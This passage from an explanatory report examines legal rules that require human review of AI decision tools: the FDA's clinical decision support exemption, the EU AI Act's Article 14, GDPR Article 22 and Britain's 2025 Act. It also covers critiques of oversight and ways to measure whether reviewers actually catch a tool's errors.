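A hospital group could test these remedies by randomly assigning some doctors to regular practice without the tool and comparing their unaided detection rates with their colleagues' a year later. The trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the Polish one, and more in practice because some doctors are better than others. That is feasible for a few large centres. The trial should also record how often doctors find adenomas that the AI fails to mark, since a doctor could keep her unaided skill but stop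 using it whenever the tool is on.

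## Rules that require a human check

A hospital can measure whether its doctors still find what a tool misses, but the law rarely requires it to. Most rules about human checking require only that a competent person can review the machine's suggestion and is free to reject it. In the United States, software that meets this condition can be exempt from regulation. In the European Union, meeting it will be one of the requirements for selling a high-risk system.

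### The American test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software. Under the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, clinical decision support is not a device if it meets four conditions:

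- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables her to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she is not meant to "rely primarily" on it.

Developers of exempt software do not have to show the FDA that it is accurate, so the professional's review takes the place of the regulator's. But the exemption depends on the developer intending the software to make that review possible, and the law does not require anyone to carry out the review or show that reviewers catch errors. The FDA can bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but it must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days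 for comment.

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly in published guidance. According to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the agency classified software that produced a risk score for a particular disease as a device, because it considered the score a specific output and not a recommendation. It also classified software as a device if it offered a single answer instead of a list of options.

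In January 2026, the FDA replaced this guidance with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which omits the statement about risk scores. Software that gives a single answer still fails the test in principle, but the FDA will not enforce the rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define when only one option is appropriate.

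The FDA also changed its reason for regulating software that supports urgent decisions. It used to hold that such software did not provide recommendations as the law uses the term. Now its main reason is that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. This is more convincing, since an urgent alert may be a good recommendation that nobody has time to check.

For less urgent decisions, the guidance recommends that developers describe the software's inputs and explain how, and on which patients, they developed and tested it. The software should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected data for her patient. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the text, developers should put the most useful information first to avoid overloading her. These are recommendations, so developers can meet the test in other ways.

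### An interaction alert and a risk score

An alert might warn a doctor that an antibiotic will strengthen the effect of a patient's warfarin, and link to the drug's official label. The FDA lists alerts of this kind among its examples of exempt software. They are exempt because the doctor can open the label and confirm the interaction, even though clinicians often wrongly dismiss such alerts.

The 12% risk score is a harder case. Suppose it predicts whether a patient will return to hospital with heart failure within 30 days. In 2022, the FDA would have counted it as a device. In 2026, the FDA gave examples of scores that it will not regulate, including one for future heart problems, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and one for the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. But it will still regulate a score that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours.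 Thirty days is between these, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has not said where the line is. The FDA also still regulates software that predicts heart-failure admissions from readings such as daily heart rate, so the developer could not be sure that this score would go unregulated.

It is clearer that the FDA would regulate the score if the developer keeps its workings secret. The FDA gives the example of a tool that uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to list follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and nobody needs its advice urgently. The FDA would still regulate it, because doctors can't see which information it uses, whether its developers tested it on separate data, or which factors most influenced its recommendation.

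| Condition | Interaction alert citing the label | Risk score with inputs and tests disclosed | Black-box risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met | Met, if it uses only the ordinary record | Met, if it uses only the ordinary record |
| Uses medical information | Met | Met, if the inputs are well established | Uncertain |
| Gives a recommendation | Met | Doubtful, but the FDA may not enforce | Doubtful |
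| Basis open to independent review | Met | Probably met, if the decision is not urgent | Not met |
| Likely result | Exempt | Probably left alone | Regulated as a device |

The developer could move the score from the last column to the one before it by publishing the missing information. The doctor could then see that the score leaves out the death of the patient's wife, but still couldn't tell whether 12% was right.

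The main weakness of the American test is that it depends on whether a doctor can review the *basis* for a suggestion, whereas Fok and Weld argued that people catch errors when they can verify the *answer*. A drug label lets her do both, but a list of inputs lets her review only the basis. Disclosure may also exempt the developer from showing the FDA that the score is accurate across many patients. The guidance recommends showing such results to doctors instead, who have less time and usually less training to judge them. Gonzalez and Newberger, whose firm advises device companies, also warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

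### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in hiring, credit and policing, and many AI-based medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

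Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. A developer might argue that a page in the manual satisfies this duty. Awareness alone would also be a poor safeguard against problems the tool misses, since it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator study.

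The general duty to make oversight effective is more demanding but hard to enforce. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but needs many cases with known answers to find out whether overseers notice wrong suggestions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess such requirements. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules.

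Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. False matches can do the most harm in policing, migration, border control and asylum, but the rule does not apply in these areas if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

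A second person helps less if both people find the same faces confusing. Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms 20 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes were independent, they would confirm only four of the same matches. But suppose 25 of the 100 are close lookalikes, and each officer confirms 70% of those and about 3% of the others. Each still confirms about 20, but about 12 of those are now the same matches. If the second officer can see the first one's answer, the overlap may be even larger. The rule also doesn't help when the software fails to match a wanted person.

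These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety law. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group. A system already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly.

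### When is human involvement meaningful?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2018 guidelines, European regulators said that an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee merely approve every decision. The reviewer's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and she must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

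In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. Under this ruling, how reviewers actually behave matters as well as their formal powers. But a high rate of agreement with the score would not show whether loan officers were checking it.

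Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, though ministers can make regulations about particular kinds of case.

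The same Act made it easier for organisations to automate significant decisions, provided that people can learn about the decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, remain more strictly limited. A British hospital that used a risk score to decide which patients received a home visit would therefore have good reason to show that its nurses were meaningfully involved. Having a nurse who knows the patients and can change the list would help to show this, but probably not if the nurse has only ten seconds for each name.

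### Green's criticism

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, a policy researcher then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, so the protection is largely imaginary. He also argued that the promise of protection makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools, because officials and vendors can answer objections by saying that a person makes the final decision.

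In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis. The sentencing judge had seen a score for his risk of reoffending, produced by a program whose owner kept its workings secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores if they received a written warning about the program's limits and did not treat the score as decisive. But a judge can't tell from the warning whether the score is wrong for a particular defendant.

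The experiments on human checking only partly support Green's first criticism. People can catch errors when they can recognise the right answer, as Dusunceli Atman's senior trainees did. The criticism is strongest when they can't recognise it, as with most risk scores. Green's second criticism holds even if reviewers catch some errors, because a government that counts on them to catch nearly all may still approve a tool it should have rejected.

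Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and evidence before the agency adopted the algorithm.

### The person nearest the machine

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of another danger, that the nearest human in a complex automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

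In one example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only one a criminal court held responsible, although Uber had contributed to the failure.

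Rules about signing documents can also require a person to check a machine's output. A lawyer who signs a document filed in a US federal court certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into its claims. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and a colleague signed the result without reading the cases it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. This was fair because either lawyer could easily have checked the cases, whereas a doctor who signs off a 12% risk score has no similarly easy way to check it.

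The prospect of blame also changes how people check. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who expects such verdicts has a reason to accept doubtful flags and less reason to worry about missing a bleed that the AI also missed.

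European rules could add to the problem. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the developer's instructions. A developer could then protect itself with a long list of checks that nobody has time to carry out. A fairer rule would hold the overseer responsible for checks that she had the time, evidence and skill to make, her employer for an impossible workload, and the developer for errors that it hid or could have prevented.

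### Why require a person at all?

A human checker can respond to objections that the software can't take into account. If a patient says that nobody can look after him at home, a nurse can add him to the list for a visit. She needs the authority to override the software's score, but she doesn't need to know how it works. Her check is useful even if she is worse than the software at predicting who will return to hospital.

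Requiring a named decision-maker also gives people someone to question. Without one, a hospital can blame the developer, who can blame the hospital's data. Elish's argument is a reason to ensure that the named person has real control, but not a reason to name nobody.

People can also catch obvious errors that a machine misses. From 2015 Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. The scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits. The scheme would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and she would be told to pay money back. An official who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake at once.

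Officials investigated such mismatches by hand before the scheme began. Without that work, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Green could reply that the method was wrong, and that officials correcting one debt at a time might have kept a bad scheme going. But people who see many cases are also well placed to discover that a method is wrong. At least one compliance officer reported the problem to senior officials, yet the scheme continued for more than two years. Reviewers therefore need a way to stop a faulty tool as well as to correct its results.

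### Evidence instead of a signature

A signature shows that somebody approved a suggestion, not that her approval made it any safer. A regulator could ask the developer or employer for better evidence:

- how accurate the tool is alone, reviewers are alone, and the two are together, on the same kind of cases
- how many of the tool's own errors reviewers catch, and how many right suggestions they spoil
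- how long a proper check takes, and how much time reviewers have
- what happens when they overrule the tool, including whether anyone penalises them for it

Planted errors and audits of accepted suggestions could provide continuing evidence once the tool is in use.

The regulator could then test a claim about human checking. Suppose a tool is wrong in 4% of cases and the regulator allows at most 1% of cases to end in an error. Reviewers would have to catch at least 75% of the tool's errors, ignoring any correct suggestions they spoil. If they catch 60%, then 1.6% of cases still end in an error and the tool fails. If they catch 240 out of 300 realistic errors, or 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 84%, which is just enough. With fewer errors in the test, or large differences between reviewers, it would be unclear whether they catch enough.

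Existing rules leave some room for such tests. The FDA's guidance says that some developers may need usability testing to show that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. European regulators could also treat measured catch rates as evidence that oversight is effective.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the FDA acknowledges some users may not recognise wrong outputs. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which could include independent clinicians reviewing samples of its real outputs. The discussion paper is not official guidance, and the FDA is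 taking comments until 19 October.

One of the FDA's proposed tests is *shadow deployment*, in which the device runs on real patients but clinicians don't see its output. This would show how often clinicians working alone miss the same problems as the device. If they missed clearly more of those problems once they could see its output, that would be evidence of automation bias. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, favours doing much of the testing after a device goes on sale because this would save developers money. But patients would then bear more of the risk while the evidence was being collected, so this approach is easier to defend for a tool whose errors do little harm.

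Such tests would be expensive, and a small developer could not run a large trial for every update. A regulator could reserve the full set for tools whose errors cause serious harm, and let hospitals pool their results. For risk scores, the regulator would have to rely on patients' outcomes instead of planted errors. A developer that can't show that reviewers catch its tool's errors could sell the tool only if it were safe enough to use unchecked.
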